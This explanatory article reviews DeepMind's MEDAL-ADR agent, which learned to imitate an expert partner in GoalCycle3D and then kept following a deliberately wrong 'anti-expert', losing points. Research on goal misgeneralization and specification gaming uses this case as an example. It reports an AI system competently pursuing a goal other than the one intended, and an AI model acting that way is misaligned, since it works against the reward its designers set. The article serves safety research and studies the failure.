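# Cultural transmission agents that follow a partner even when it misleads them

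## Learning from reward and learning from others

MEDAL-ADR is an agent that DeepMind researchers trained in 2022 to learn a task by watching another player do it. The agent steers an avatar around a simulated 3D world called GoalCycle3D and earns points for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order that it isn't shown. During training, a scripted bot called the expert usually accompanied it and visited the spheres in the correct order. Following the expert earned points, and the agent became very good at it. After training, researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed that bot too and kept losing points, although it could observe its own reward.

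Most of what is known about this case comes from three papers. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team described the agent in a March 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and listed its tendency to follow incorrect demonstrations as a limitation. That October, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) opened *Goal Misgeneralization* with the example of the agent following an anti-expert, which Edward Hughes, one of the agent's developers, had pointed out to them. The journal version of the March preprint, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *Nature Communications* on 28 November 2023.

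### Reward, memory and what the agent cannot see

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, without telling it which actions to take. The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the standard picture of a loop in which the environment provides a state, the agent selects an action, the environment responds with a reward, and the next step begins. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One complete run is an episode, which in GoalCycle3D lasts 1,800 steps.

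Training adjusts the policy, here the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. DeepMind's team set it at 0.99387, so a point 163 steps ahead is worth about 37 per cent of a point now, and episodes are long compared with 163 steps.

After training, the researchers test the agent by freezing its weights and placing it in worlds they held back. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare this to the split between training and test data in ordinary machine learning. The test shows whether the agent has merely memorised its routes.

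"Learning from a partner" can mean two things. During training, the agent's weights change slowly over a very large number of episodes. During a test episode, the weights are frozen and only the contents of the agent's memory change. A penalty at test time therefore does not change the weights. The network receives the penalty as an input on the next step, along with its view of the world, and the agent will respond to it sensibly only if training has already produced a policy that does so.

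The agent needs a memory because no single observation in GoalCycle3D reveals the correct order of the spheres. Much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. Researchers call a setting partially observable when the agent cannot see all of that information. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) explains that a policy based only on the latest observation is insufficient in such settings. The usual remedy is a recurrent network, which compresses past observations into a fixed set of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it at each step. MEDAL-ADR uses a common type, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), with 512 units. To act on where its partner went a few hundred steps ago, or on which sphere lost it a point, the agent must retain some trace of the event in its hidden state.

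### Copying without a reward for copying

Machine learning has long had methods, called imitation learning, whose explicit goal is to make an agent copy an expert. In the simplest, behavioural cloning, developers record which action an expert took in each state and train a policy to match those actions as closely as possible, so a policy that reproduces a bad expert's mistakes has still met its training target. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), adds that the agent is not generally supposed to outperform its expert.

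MEDAL-ADR was rewarded only for its own visits to spheres, and it had no recorded demonstrations to fit. An additional training objective made its memory keep track of where the partner was, but did not reward it for going there. The agent still learned to imitate, by what Bhoopchand and colleagues describe as correlating improved expected return with the ability to reproduce the other player's behaviour. Roughly, an untrained agent that wanders into spheres at random collects penalties, but when it happens to enter them close behind the expert, it collects points. Each update makes the actions that preceded the points more probable, so over many episodes the agent learns to follow the expert.

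The agent learned to imitate only because imitation earned it points, so it is odd that it also follows the anti-expert. This would be unsurprising in a behavioural clone, which is trained to copy.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes a short proof that imitation can arise in this way only if something is hidden from the agent. If the agent sees everything that determines its reward, it keeps a separate value estimate for every possible state, and the expert's behaviour doesn't affect the reward, then the value of each action is the same whatever the expert does, and the agent gains nothing by watching it. When the correct order is hidden, the expert's path provides evidence about it with much less effort than trial and error.

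*Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier DeepMind paper by Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), describes a family of tasks that differ only in where the reward lies, with one drawn at random for each episode. An agent on its own must settle for a policy that does tolerably well on average. When a partner that knows the task is present, part of the agent's observation, s′, shows the partner. If some function g(s′) recovers which task is running, the agent can switch to the best policy for that task. In principle, the partner's presence cannot leave the agent worse off, because the agent can still ignore it.

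That last step is sound when the partner's policy is fixed. Borsa and colleagues note that when the other player changes its policy, the environment's dynamics also change from the learner's perspective. A policy that was optimal with the old partner may therefore not be optimal with a new one.

### Two gridworld predecessors

Borsa and colleagues ran their experiments in gridworlds, flat mazes made of square cells. The goal was in one of eight corners across two rooms. The teacher knew which corner, and the learner was rewarded only for reaching it. The teacher made no difference to the learner's final performance when the learner could see the whole maze, including the goal. When the goal was hidden, a learner with a teacher needed fewer steps than one without. When the researchers limited the learner's view to a window around itself and added rooms, it sought out the teacher, got as close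 to it as possible and followed it to the goal.

This strategy carried over to a nine-room maze without further training, but the agent depended on the teacher. Without the teacher, the agent was "quite lost" and waited for the teacher to appear, without trying to leave the room it started in. The researchers removed this dependence by hiding the teacher with a probability that they raised in stages from 0.25 to 1, after which the agent managed alone. They suggested next studying teachers whose goals diverge from the learner's.

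The task came from the second predecessor, *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* by Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020). They built Goal Cycle, a 13 × 13 grid with identical-looking goal tiles, in which an agent gains 1 point for each tile it enters in the right order and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on this task even when the learner could see experts, and they explain this algebraically. Their training method weights each action by the reward that followed it in the episode. If the learner sees a perfect demonstration but earns nothing itself, every weight is zero and the demonstration does not change the network.

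They added a second training task, predicting the next observation, which the network cannot do well without modelling how the expert moves. With this task, most training runs produced agents that outscored the experts, though some runs failed entirely. These experts were not told the correct order and had to find it by trial and error. The agents outscored them by waiting while the experts incurred the penalties, then following them.

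When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, their agents did not come to rely on others. The learners could also judge by colour who was worth following, since each avatar shifted from red towards blue as it collected reward and went back to red after a penalty. Agents in GoalCycle3D have no such cue. Their sensors report colour only for spheres, so a partner that keeps incurring penalties looks the same as one that keeps collecting reward.

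Neither earlier agent could watch a demonstration, lose sight of the demonstrator and carry on from memory within the same episode. The weaned agent of Borsa and colleagues had instead learned its maze over many episodes. Ndousse and colleagues also relied on changes across training, preserving their agent's ability to work alone by making 75 per cent of later training episodes solitary. DeepMind's team later trained a close relative of the Ndousse agent in GoalCycle3D for comparison, and it could not keep solving the task after the expert left.

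### Why DeepMind wanted an agent that learns from others

Recall mattered because the team defined cultural transmission as acquiring information from another individual in real time and being able to use it later. Cooking a recipe the day after seeing it on television would count, but only being able to cook along with the presenter would not.

The first of the preprint's three motives is practical: people constantly show one another how things work, as when a colleague demonstrates the office printer, and a machine meant to be useful among people should be able to learn the same way. The journal version adds the examples of construction sites and household robots, where collecting large sets of human demonstrations is expensive and raises privacy concerns.

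Another reason to learn from others is exploration. In a large 3D world with sparse reward, an agent acting at random may hardly ever find anything worth learning from, while a few moments of human behaviour can show it where to look. This reason is the one most closely tied to the problem of agents following misleading partners, because a demonstration saves the agent from exploring for itself, which is also how it would discover that the demonstration was wrong.

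The team's most ambitious motive is cultural evolution, which it calls "arguably the fastest known intelligence-generating process." It hopes that populations of agents that learn from one another might accumulate skills over generations, as human societies have, and so become more generally capable. According to the preprint, evolution requires variation, selection and inheritance. MEDAL-ADR supplied the inheritance. The team suggested that training with a suitable range of experts might provide selection among pieces of knowledge, but this agent had met only near-perfect experts, and an agent that passes on whatever it sees would also pass on errors.

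### Three ways for a trained agent to go wrong

"The agent did the wrong thing" can describe quite different faults. Take a software assistant that books flights for a traveller called Alice.

The assistant's designers might score it on money saved and forget that Alice hates changing planes. The assistant then books cheap itineraries with three stops. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes this as specification gaming, in which a system exploits its designers' poor choice of what to reward.

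Or suppose that the reward is fine, but an airline changes its date format and the assistant starts booking random days or stalls halfway through the form. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization, meaning that a policy acts incompetently in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

Shah and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralization with a version of this same assistant. It learns from Alice's past choices how to weight three features of a flight: fare, number of stops, and whether it is at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and stops most of all. In both of the choices it learns from, she happened to take a non-stop night flight over alternatives that each had a stop. The weights +1, −5 and +2 explain those choices equally well. An assistant that learns these weights will later competently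 choose an expensive night flight when a cheap daytime one is available. All the feedback was correct, but there was too little of it to distinguish the two sets of weights.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still uses this scheme. It names the two possible sources of misalignment as specification gaming, which arises from a flawed specification, and goal misgeneralization, which arises from underspecification.

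MEDAL-ADR can also fail by losing competence. When Shah and colleagues flipped its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it still avoided obstacles and moved smoothly between spheres, so they classify that failure as goal misgeneralization. This failure also lowers the score more, because the agent keeps losing points as it skilfully visits spheres in the wrong order, while standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 point.

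The right fix depends on why the agent fails. An agent that lacks skill needs better skills, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that improving an agent's model of the world can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. An agent that navigated better, for example, would have kept up with the anti-expert more easily.

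## How the agents were trained to learn from an expert partner

Telling these faults apart requires knowing what the agent could perceive, what earned it points, and what it had encountered before the anti-expert. DeepMind's team published these details in the preprint's appendices and later in a supplement to the journal article.

### The task and its rewards

Bhoopchand and colleagues divide each task into a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a randomly generated square of bumpy ground with obstacles. Upright obstacles block the avatar's path and view, and the avatar has to jump over or crouch under the long horizontal ones. The game is the rule for scoring points by visiting spheres. The expert was the only co-player that mattered in training.

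At the start of each episode the simulation places the spheres at random and draws a cyclic order, for example red, blue, green, yellow and then red again. It rewards that order and its reverse. The colours, drawn from a set of eight, let a player tell the spheres apart but give no clue to the order. Each player collects its own points, as follows:

- The first sphere a player enters in an episode earns +1, whichever it is.
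- Each correct next sphere earns +1.
- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the player continues as if that sphere had been its first.
- Going back into the sphere it has just left earns 0.

There are n! ways to line up n spheres, but a cycle has no beginning, so n line-ups describe each cycle and there are only (n − 1)! different orders. Two of them are rewarded, so a player who guesses at random at the start is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five. The best agents trained on five-sphere games and never on four-sphere games.

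A player gets feedback on every visit, so it need not commit to a whole order in advance. Under these rules, a player with a memory can solve the four-sphere game while losing at most one point. Suppose it enters sphere A and then B. If it loses a point at B, then B must be opposite A in the cycle, which settles the order. If it earns a point, it tries C next, and the result shows whether C or D comes after B. With five spheres, a player experimenting in this way can lose two or more points.

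Visiting spheres at random is a poor strategy in the five-sphere game. After a fresh start, two of the other four spheres are correct, because either direction is allowed. One correct move fixes the direction, and then only one of the four is correct. Over many visits, a random visitor loses an average of about a fifth of a point per sphere, whereas it would break even in the four-sphere game.

The rewards also made visiting all the spheres in the intended order the best way to earn points. In flat worlds 32 metres across, a bot that followed the full order of a representative five-sphere game averaged 23.5 points, or roughly one sphere every 77 steps. A bot that circled only four of the five spheres lost a point on every lap and averaged 12.6. Shuttling between two spheres earned 1.2.

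### What the agent senses

The agent perceives the world through simulated LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances by casting rays. A grid of 14 × 14 rays spreads out in all directions, including behind the agent. Each ray returns the type of the first object it hits (terrain, sphere, avatar or one of the two kinds of obstacle), the distance to it and, if it is a sphere, its colour.

Unlike the agent, human players get a camera view and see each avatar's current score in a box above it. A person in the agent's place could therefore see at a glance that a partner was doing badly.

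The agent also receives its own reward from the previous step as one extra number. The network combines this number with the processed LIDAR data and passes both to the memory. The number is 0 for nearly all of an episode, and it is −1 for a single step just after the agent enters a wrong sphere.

A second sensor, called AVATAR, measures the nearest other player's position relative to the agent. The network never receives these readings as input. They are used only during training, as the correct answers for a prediction task. The agent infers anything it knows about its partner's position from the LIDAR rays.

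At each step, the agent outputs five numbers between −1 and 1, which control moving forwards or backwards, moving sideways, turning, looking up or down, and jumping or crouching.

### Memory and the learning rule

The inputs pass through a few layers into the 512-unit LSTM. Its output, which the team calls the agent's "belief", is the only input to the rest of the network. One part uses it to choose actions, a second to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and a third to make the prediction about the partner.

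The agents learn using maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). For each situation, MPO samples 100 actions from the current policy and weights each in proportion to exp(Q/η), where Q is the estimated discounted reward that follows from the action and η is a temperature that sets how strongly MPO favours better actions. MPO then adjusts the policy to make actions with large weights more probable, and limits how far the policy can change in one update.

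The training algorithm runs the agent's LSTM memory over stretches of 800 steps, less than half an episode, so it cannot directly trace a reward back to something the agent saw 1,000 steps earlier. But 800 steps is enough for two laps of a five-sphere course at the bot's pace of 77 steps per sphere.

### The expert and expert dropout

The expert is a scripted bot that receives the correct order from the program. It finds its way with the Unity game engine's navigation tool, and jumps or crouches when it bumps into a horizontal obstacle. It is not quite optimal, because it runs through the centre of every sphere when touching the edge would be enough.

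For each task, the team randomly chose which of the two rewarded directions the expert would take, which let them check whether the agent was copying. An agent that worked out the order for itself would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. In 1,000 trials, every correct lap the trained agent completed went in the expert's direction.

The team hid the expert for parts of each episode because an agent that could always follow it would not need to remember anything. At every step, a visible expert has a small probability p of disappearing, and a hidden one has the same probability of returning. In the long run, the expert is hidden half the time, and each appearance lasts 1/p steps on average.

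Training began with p at 20/1800, so the expert appeared for 90 steps at a time on average, enough to reach one sphere or perhaps two. The agent often saw the demonstration in fragments and had to continue from memory between them. The curriculum could later move p anywhere from 2/1800 (average appearances of 900 steps) to 40/1800 (45 steps). Borsa and colleagues and Ndousse and colleagues had removed their experts only for whole episodes, which gives an agent no practice at remembering what it has just seen.

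### The attention loss

The agent's LIDAR detects a partner only through the few of its 196 rays that hit the partner's avatar. The attention loss is an additional training target meant to make the network attend to those rays. Two small layers predict the partner's current position from the belief and the agent's current action. The loss, which training reduces, is the absolute difference between this prediction and the AVATAR reading. The team gave it ten times the weight of the main learning objective and switched it off whenever the agent was alone. They also tried predicting the partner's past or future position, but predicting its current position worked best.

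An agent that ran away from the expert while tracking it perfectly would incur no attention loss. The loss probably still influences what the agent learns to do, because once the memory reliably encodes the expert's position, the network can easily learn to go there. The agent had no similar training task for remembering past rewards, so its memory was trained to keep track of lost points only so far as that helped the agent predict or earn reward.

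### The cultural transmission score

The team wanted a number for how much an agent gains from the expert, both while the expert is there and after it has gone. They run three episodes of the same task: one with the expert present throughout, one with the expert present for the first half only, and one with no expert. Write F, H and S for the agent's scores in these three episodes (full, half and solo) and E for the expert's own score. The cultural transmission score is then

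CT = ½ × (F − S)/E + ½ × (H − S)/E.

The first term measures the gain from having the expert present throughout. The second measures the gain when the expert leaves halfway, which is large only if the agent remembers what the expert did. The last column of this table comes from putting idealised scores into the formula.

| Agent | F | H | S | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task without the expert | E | E | E | 0 |
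| Follows the expert but remembers nothing | E | 0.5E | 0 | ½ + ¼ = 0.75 |
| Follows, then carries on from memory | E | E | 0 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Follows and remembers, and earns a quarter of the expert's score alone | E | E | 0.25E | ⅜ + ⅜ = 0.75 |

The first three rows are the team's own reference points. The fourth is an addition that shows an awkward property of the measure. An agent that follows and remembers perfectly scores lower if it can also do part of the task by itself. It gets 0.75, the same as an agent with no memory of the demonstration.

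An agent can also score 0.75 by following imperfectly (F = 0.8E) and remembering imperfectly (H = 0.7E). *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that the score does not distinguish well between such cases, so the team tested recall separately.

In all three episodes, any expert that appears is correct. A high score therefore means an agent makes good use of correct demonstrations. An agent that copied blindly could score the same as one that checked each demonstration against its own rewards.

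### Four phases of training in a small world

The team first trained an agent without any curriculum, on four-sphere games in a small, flat, empty world. This world is 16 × 16 metres in the preprint and 20 × 20 in the journal article, although the article's supplement still refers to 16. Both versions give the same account of the training, based on a single representative run in which the cultural transmission score rose and fell as the agent's behaviour changed.

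At first the agent learned to move and explored, but its points improved little. Then it learned to follow the expert, and the score climbed to 0.75, the value for an agent that only follows. In the third phase it began to remember the rewarded order and kept to it while the expert was hidden, and the score approached 1.

In the fourth phase, the agent's points kept rising but its cultural transmission score fell back towards 0, because it no longer needed the expert bot. It tried possible orders, used the results to identify the right one, and then followed that order more efficiently than the bot, since it did not go through the centre of each sphere. So a network with this memory, and with its own reward as an input, can learn to find the order by experiment if training continues into this phase.

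The agent apparently had to learn to follow an expert before it could learn to experiment. Agents that trained without an expert never did. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, imitation gave the agent the right starting point, and further reinforcement learning then taught it to experiment. This makes sense because an agent that can already visit spheres in a rewarded order, and remember it, has most of the skills it needs to test an order of its own.

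MEDAL-ADR, the agent that later followed the anti-expert, never reached this fourth phase. The team kept it out on purpose.

### The curriculum that kept the partner useful

Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI had used to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, starts with easy tasks and widens the range of tasks as the agent improves. OpenAI used the agent's performance on the task to decide when to widen the range. DeepMind's team used the cultural transmission score instead, partly because the maximum number of points varies between worlds, which would make fixed thresholds on points hard to set.

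For MEDAL-ADR, the curriculum controlled seven settings: the size of the world, the density of each of the two kinds of obstacle, two measures of bumpiness, the expert's speed, and the dropout probability p. Each setting had a current range. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the procedure in their supplement:

1. Every ten minutes, the system draws new settings for the simulations from the current ranges. This is long enough for 30 to 50 episodes.
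2. In some simulations it fixes one setting at the very edge of its range.
3. It runs the three special episodes (full, half and solo) to measure the cultural transmission score there.
4. If the average score at an edge is above 0.85, that edge moves outwards by one step. If it is below 0.75, the edge moves inwards. In between, it stays where it is.

The run lasted more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, for a total of about 1.2 billion steps, or well over 600,000 episodes. The ranges began to widen after about 100 hours.

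In a simpler experiment, the team let such a curriculum control only the size of the world. The size started at 16 metres, and its upper limit rose by a metre whenever the score passed 0.8. The agent went through the first three of the four phases as before. The score then stayed above 0.7 while the worlds grew to 37 metres, and the agent never became independent of the expert.

In the preprint's appendix, the team explains that it wanted to "maintain an information asymmetry between the expert and our agent", so that learning from the expert would always be better than working alone. It says it did this for expediency. The project was about imitation, and the team left independent experimentation for later work.

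The formula suggests how the curriculum achieves this, though this explanation is an inference that the team did not test separately. If an agent follows and remembers perfectly, F and H both equal E, and its score simplifies to 1 − S/E. The score is above 0.85 only if the agent earns less than 15 per cent of the expert's points when alone, and it drops below 0.75 once the agent earns more than 25 per cent. So training expands towards tasks on which the agent can do very little without its partner and withdraws from tasks that it can partly solve alone.

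The choice of which trained agent to analyse had a similar effect, because the team took a snapshot from a point in training where the average cultural transmission score was at least 0.80. If an agent scores no more than the expert, a transmission score of 0.80 means it earns at most a fifth of the expert's points when alone. MEDAL-ADR could not solve the task when left alone in a new world.

This may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. The curriculum chose the tasks but did not change the rewards, so an agent that learned to experiment would still have earned more points. And any curriculum that kept making the worlds larger might have delayed independence, because each wrong guess requires more walking in a larger world, even though there are no more possible orders to try. The team did not train an agent on a curriculum steered by points alone, which would have shown how much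 the choice of score mattered.

The curriculum succeeded in producing an agent that learns from others. The agent's cultural transmission score reached 0.85 on held-out four-sphere tasks in empty worlds, where recordings of a human player replaced the bot. It had never trained with four spheres, in worlds that large, or with a human. After a 900-step demonstration, it kept performing well for several more stretches of 900 steps, although its training episodes had ended after 1,800 steps.

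### Removing one ingredient at a time

To find out which ingredients were necessary, the team retrained the agent with one of them missing, a procedure called ablation. They trained each version from 10 random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the tasks it was trained on. For most of these comparisons, they started from MEDAL, an agent without the curriculum, and used five-sphere games in nearly empty worlds 20 metres across.

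The version without an expert also didn't need dropout or the attention loss, so it was ordinary reinforcement learning with a memory. Its average score was 0, and videos showed that these agents had learned to avoid the spheres. The team calls this "risk-averse" behaviour and attributes it to MPO's exploration, which they say is too unstructured to reveal that the spheres have a correct order. The scoring of the five-sphere game supports this explanation, because an agent that enters spheres more or less at random loses points on average, and each update makes it less likely to enter them.

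Still, a cautious agent does slightly better by entering one sphere and then stopping than by avoiding them all, because the first sphere always earns a point. The solitary agents that Ndousse and colleagues trained on their gridworld version of the task learned to do this, going to a single goal and stopping there.

This result matters for interpreting the anti-expert test. These solitary agents received their own reward as an input, as MEDAL-ADR did, and had a memory to store it in. In training, they still learned only to avoid penalties and did not learn to use them to find the right order.

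The score also fell to 0 when the team removed the agent's memory by replacing the LSTM with an ordinary network of the same size that responds only to its current input. This agent did not follow the expert even while the expert was in sight, perhaps because the expert was out of sight too often for the agent to learn to follow it.

Without the attention loss, the score was again 0. These agents had an expert present for much of their training but ignored it and tried to learn as if they were alone. The team also trained a simple classifier to detect whether the expert was present from the output of the LSTM, the agents' memory. The classifier was accurate for agents trained with the attention loss but performed poorly for those trained without it. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler world or a stronger learning algorithm might make the attention loss unnecessary.

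Removing dropout did less damage. Agents whose expert never left collected points sooner than the full version did, because they could always rely on the expert. This version, which closely resembles the Ndousse agent, could not carry on after the expert left.

The curriculum mattered in complex worlds with many obstacles. An agent that faced the hardest settings from the start barely learned anything. Another agent, trained on tasks drawn evenly from the whole range of difficulty, reached only about half of MEDAL-ADR's cultural transmission score.

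### No partner in training was ever wrong

The curriculum varied the expert's speed, from 7 to 14 in the simulation's units, and how often it disappeared. The preprint describes the tasks as decreasing in "expert reliability" as training went on, meaning that the expert could be slow or absent. But whenever the expert was visible, it was heading to a correct sphere, as Shah and colleagues also describe.

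The agent did lose points during training, even with the expert present, but the rules imply that following was still the right response. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, and the agent enters A before it notices the expert heading for C. It follows and loses a point, because C is not next to A in either direction. But the game now treats C as the agent's first sphere, so the agent earns a point when it follows the expert to D and another at every sphere after that. An agent that joins an expert partway round can lose at most one point in this way. Any further penalty means the agent has entered a sphere the expert did not choose, which it can avoid by following more closely.

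With the anti-expert, the agent loses a point at one sphere after another while following perfectly. It had never met that pattern in training.

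## What the agents did when the partner was wrong

The first published evidence that MEDAL-ADR follows a partner even when the partner is wrong comes from tests DeepMind's team ran to measure how faithfully the agent copied and how well it coped with unfamiliar partners. In most of these tests, the partner was right.

### Copying the direction of a lap

One test, the two-action task, came from animal psychology, where Dawson and Foss introduced it in a 1965 study of budgerigars. The experimenter chooses a problem with two solutions and shows half the animals one solution and half the other. If most animals then use the solution they saw, they probably learned it by watching.

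In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the two rewarded directions. The team ran pairs of episodes in which the expert went round one way in the first and the opposite way in the second, and checked the direction of every complete, correct lap the agent made. Over 1,000 trials, the agent matched the expert's direction perfectly, both while the expert was there and after it had left, according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*.

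But the measure counts only correct laps, and the expert in these trials was always correct. Copying never lowered the agent's score, so the test doesn't show what the agent does when copying would lower it.

### A partner that moves erratically

The team also tested the agent with the expert bot moving at speeds from 7.2 to 16.4 in the simulation's units. The agent coped well across this range, although it had trained only with speeds from 9.0 to 13.7. The team then added random noise to the bot's movements, something the agent had never encountered in training.

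These episodes took place in flat, empty worlds 23 metres across, with five spheres. The bot left after 900 of the 1,800 steps. The team divided the agent's score over the whole episode by what a noise-free expert earns in 900 steps. An agent that follows perfectly and remembers nothing gets 1 on this scale, and one that follows and remembers perfectly gets 2.

At noise levels up to 30 per cent, the agent could work out the correct path and recall it. Between 30 and 50 per cent, it no longer remembered the path reliably, but it still collected points by following the bot while it was present. Above 50 per cent, the bot could not do the task, so the agent had nothing useful to follow. The journal version leaves this experiment out.

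The noise disturbed how the bot moved, but the bot still aimed for the correct sphere, so staying close to it remained a good way to earn points. The result shows that the agent tolerated a clumsy partner, but not whether it would tolerate a skilful one with the wrong destination. Continuing to follow after a penalty helps when a noisy expert blunders through a wrong sphere, because the agent keeps a useful guide, but it could hurt when the partner has the wrong destination.

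### Four single episodes

The team tried a partner with the wrong destination in four episodes, which the preprint presents as plots. Each plot shows the positions of the agent and the bot along one axis of the world over time. Colours mark the spheres they entered, and crosses mark when the agent entered a wrong one.

| Partner in the first half | Partner in the second half | What the agent did | In the journal version |
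|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Failed to solve the task | Yes |
| Right | Gone | Continued in the correct order | Yes |
| Wrong | Gone | Repeated the wrong path | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Followed the partner into error | No |

In the first two episodes, the agent couldn't solve the task alone, but after half an episode with a correct partner it could continue by itself.

The episode in which a wrong partner leaves is more surprising, because the agent kept making the same wrong visits after the partner had gone. Simply following any avatar it could see would not explain this, so the agent must have stored the route. The penalties it had received along the way had not stopped it from using that route.

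Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agent remembers a path across the ground or the order of the coloured spheres. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the expert leaves, while keeping the order the same. The agent would go to the spheres' new positions if it remembers the order, or retrace its old steps if it remembers a path.

In the remaining episode, the partner was right for 900 steps and then began going to wrong spheres, and the agent followed it. An expert in a large, flat world can complete more than two laps in 900 steps, and the agent had been earning points throughout. If the partner had left instead, the agent would probably have continued in the correct order, as it did in the episode where the partner left. This is the only published test in which the agent had good reason to know the right order before its partner started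 to mislead it. If it did know the order, it gave the partner's current movements priority over its own memory.

That would be an important finding if it were well established, but it rests on one episode, which the journal version omits. The other three plots also show one episode each. The journal article came with source data for most of its figures, but not for these plots, because the team generated the episodes on the fly and didn't log them. Readers therefore can't tell how often the agent behaves this way or whether it sometimes stops following its partner. The preprint's list of limitations does describe the behaviour in general terms, saying that the agent "happily follows an incorrect demonstration" and reproduces it after the expert has gone.

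### How the example reached the safety researchers

Edward Hughes, who told Shah and colleagues about the behaviour, helped conceive the cultural transmission project and was one of the preprint's two corresponding authors. The two groups were evidently in touch before the preprint appeared in March 2022, because its limitations section already uses the term "objective misgeneralisation" for the behaviour and cites a forthcoming paper by Shah's group under an earlier title, *Objective misgeneralization: A consequential robustness failure*.

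Shah and colleagues describe the case as found "in the wild", unlike most of their other examples. They built one of the others, a gridworld with monsters, to produce the failure. The agent trained in episodes of only 25 steps, when monsters are almost always nearby and shields are valuable. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned it points. MEDAL-ADR's developers had trained it to learn from a partner, without trying to produce a failure, and it already tended to follow a bad partner when someone checked.

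Shah and colleagues say that examples designed to go wrong reveal little about how likely the problem is in practice. The cultural transmission example was not designed to go wrong, so it is slightly better evidence that such failures arise in ordinary research. However, a single example cannot show how often they occur, and a researcher still had to design the misleading partner.

### The anti-expert experiment

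Shah's group then tested the behaviour by pairing the trained MEDAL-ADR agent with three scripted bots: the expert, the anti-expert and a bot that acted at random. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds, in 32 × 32 metre worlds with five spheres and both kinds of obstacle. The researchers removed expert dropout, so the partner was never hidden.

They reported the agent's mean score for each pairing with a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew 100 scores from the original 100, allowing repeats, and measured how much the mean varied.

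The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy. With a correct partner, the same agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first attempt.

The pairing with the expert serves as the control. Without it, a low score with the anti-expert might have meant only that the worlds were too hard for the agent. The agent had trained in worlds of 20 to 26 metres, according to the supplement by Bhoopchand and colleagues, and a 32-metre world has about 50% more area than the largest of those. Since the expert and the anti-expert led the agent through worlds of the same kind, the size of the world cannot explain the difference between the two scores.

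World size may still have affected how persistently the agent followed. As DeepMind's team made the terrain harder, MEDAL-ADR's memory failed first, and in the hardest worlds it could follow almost perfectly but could not remember the route. An agent in a large, cluttered world might also be worse at remembering which spheres had lost it points, and so less able to stop following a partner that misled it. Testing the same three pairings in worlds of 20 to 26 metres would settle this, but neither group has published such a test.

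Removing dropout probably matters less. The supplement counts zero dropout as outside the training range, but the agent would have had some experience of partners that never left. At the lowest dropout setting in training, an expert visible at the start has a (1 − 2/1800)¹⁷⁹⁹ chance, or about 13.5 per cent, of staying visible for the whole episode.

The experiment has two other limitations. The 100 seeds varied the test episodes but not the training, so the confidence intervals describe how one trained agent performs across many worlds. A second agent trained the same way might be more or less inclined to follow. The experiment is strong evidence that the agent tends to follow a wrong partner, but the anti-expert was wrong from the start and never left, so the experiment does not repeat the two most puzzling episodes from the preprint. In one, the agent kept to a wrong route after the partner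 had left, and in the other, it abandoned a correct order when the partner abandoned it.

### What following an anti-expert costs

The scoring rules determine what a perfect follower of an anti-expert would earn. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and the agent enters A first. It earns a point because the first sphere always scores. The correct next spheres are A's neighbours in the cycle, B and E, so an anti-expert must go to C or D.

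Suppose the anti-expert goes from A to C. The agent follows and loses a point, and C now counts as the first sphere. C's neighbours are B and D, so the wrong choices are A and E. If the anti-expert does not double back to A, it must go to E, and by the same reasoning then to B, D and back to A.

| Visit | Sphere | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | C | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | E | −1 | −1 |
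| 4 | B | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | D | −1 | −3 |
| 6 | A | −1 | −4 |

After k visits, the follower has gained one point and lost k − 1, so its score is 1 − (k − 1) = 2 − k. If it had followed an expert, it would have k points. The gap is 2k − 2 points and grows by two with every visit.

The expert bot averages 23.5 points in flat five-sphere worlds of the same size. An agent that followed an anti-expert at that pace for a whole episode would make 23 or 24 visits and finish with −21 or −22, and its network would have received more than 20 separate penalties as inputs. This is a rough estimate of the worst case, since obstacles slow both players and leave time for fewer visits.

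If the five letters stand around a circle in the correct order, the anti-expert's route (A, C, E, B, D) traces a five-pointed star. Like an expert's route, it visits every sphere once per lap and then repeats. Ignoring direction, there are 12 ways to tour five spheres. One is correct, and of the other 11, only the star is wrong at every step. Each of the remaining 10 has at least one pair of spheres that are neighbours in the correct order, so an agent following it would sometimes gain a point.

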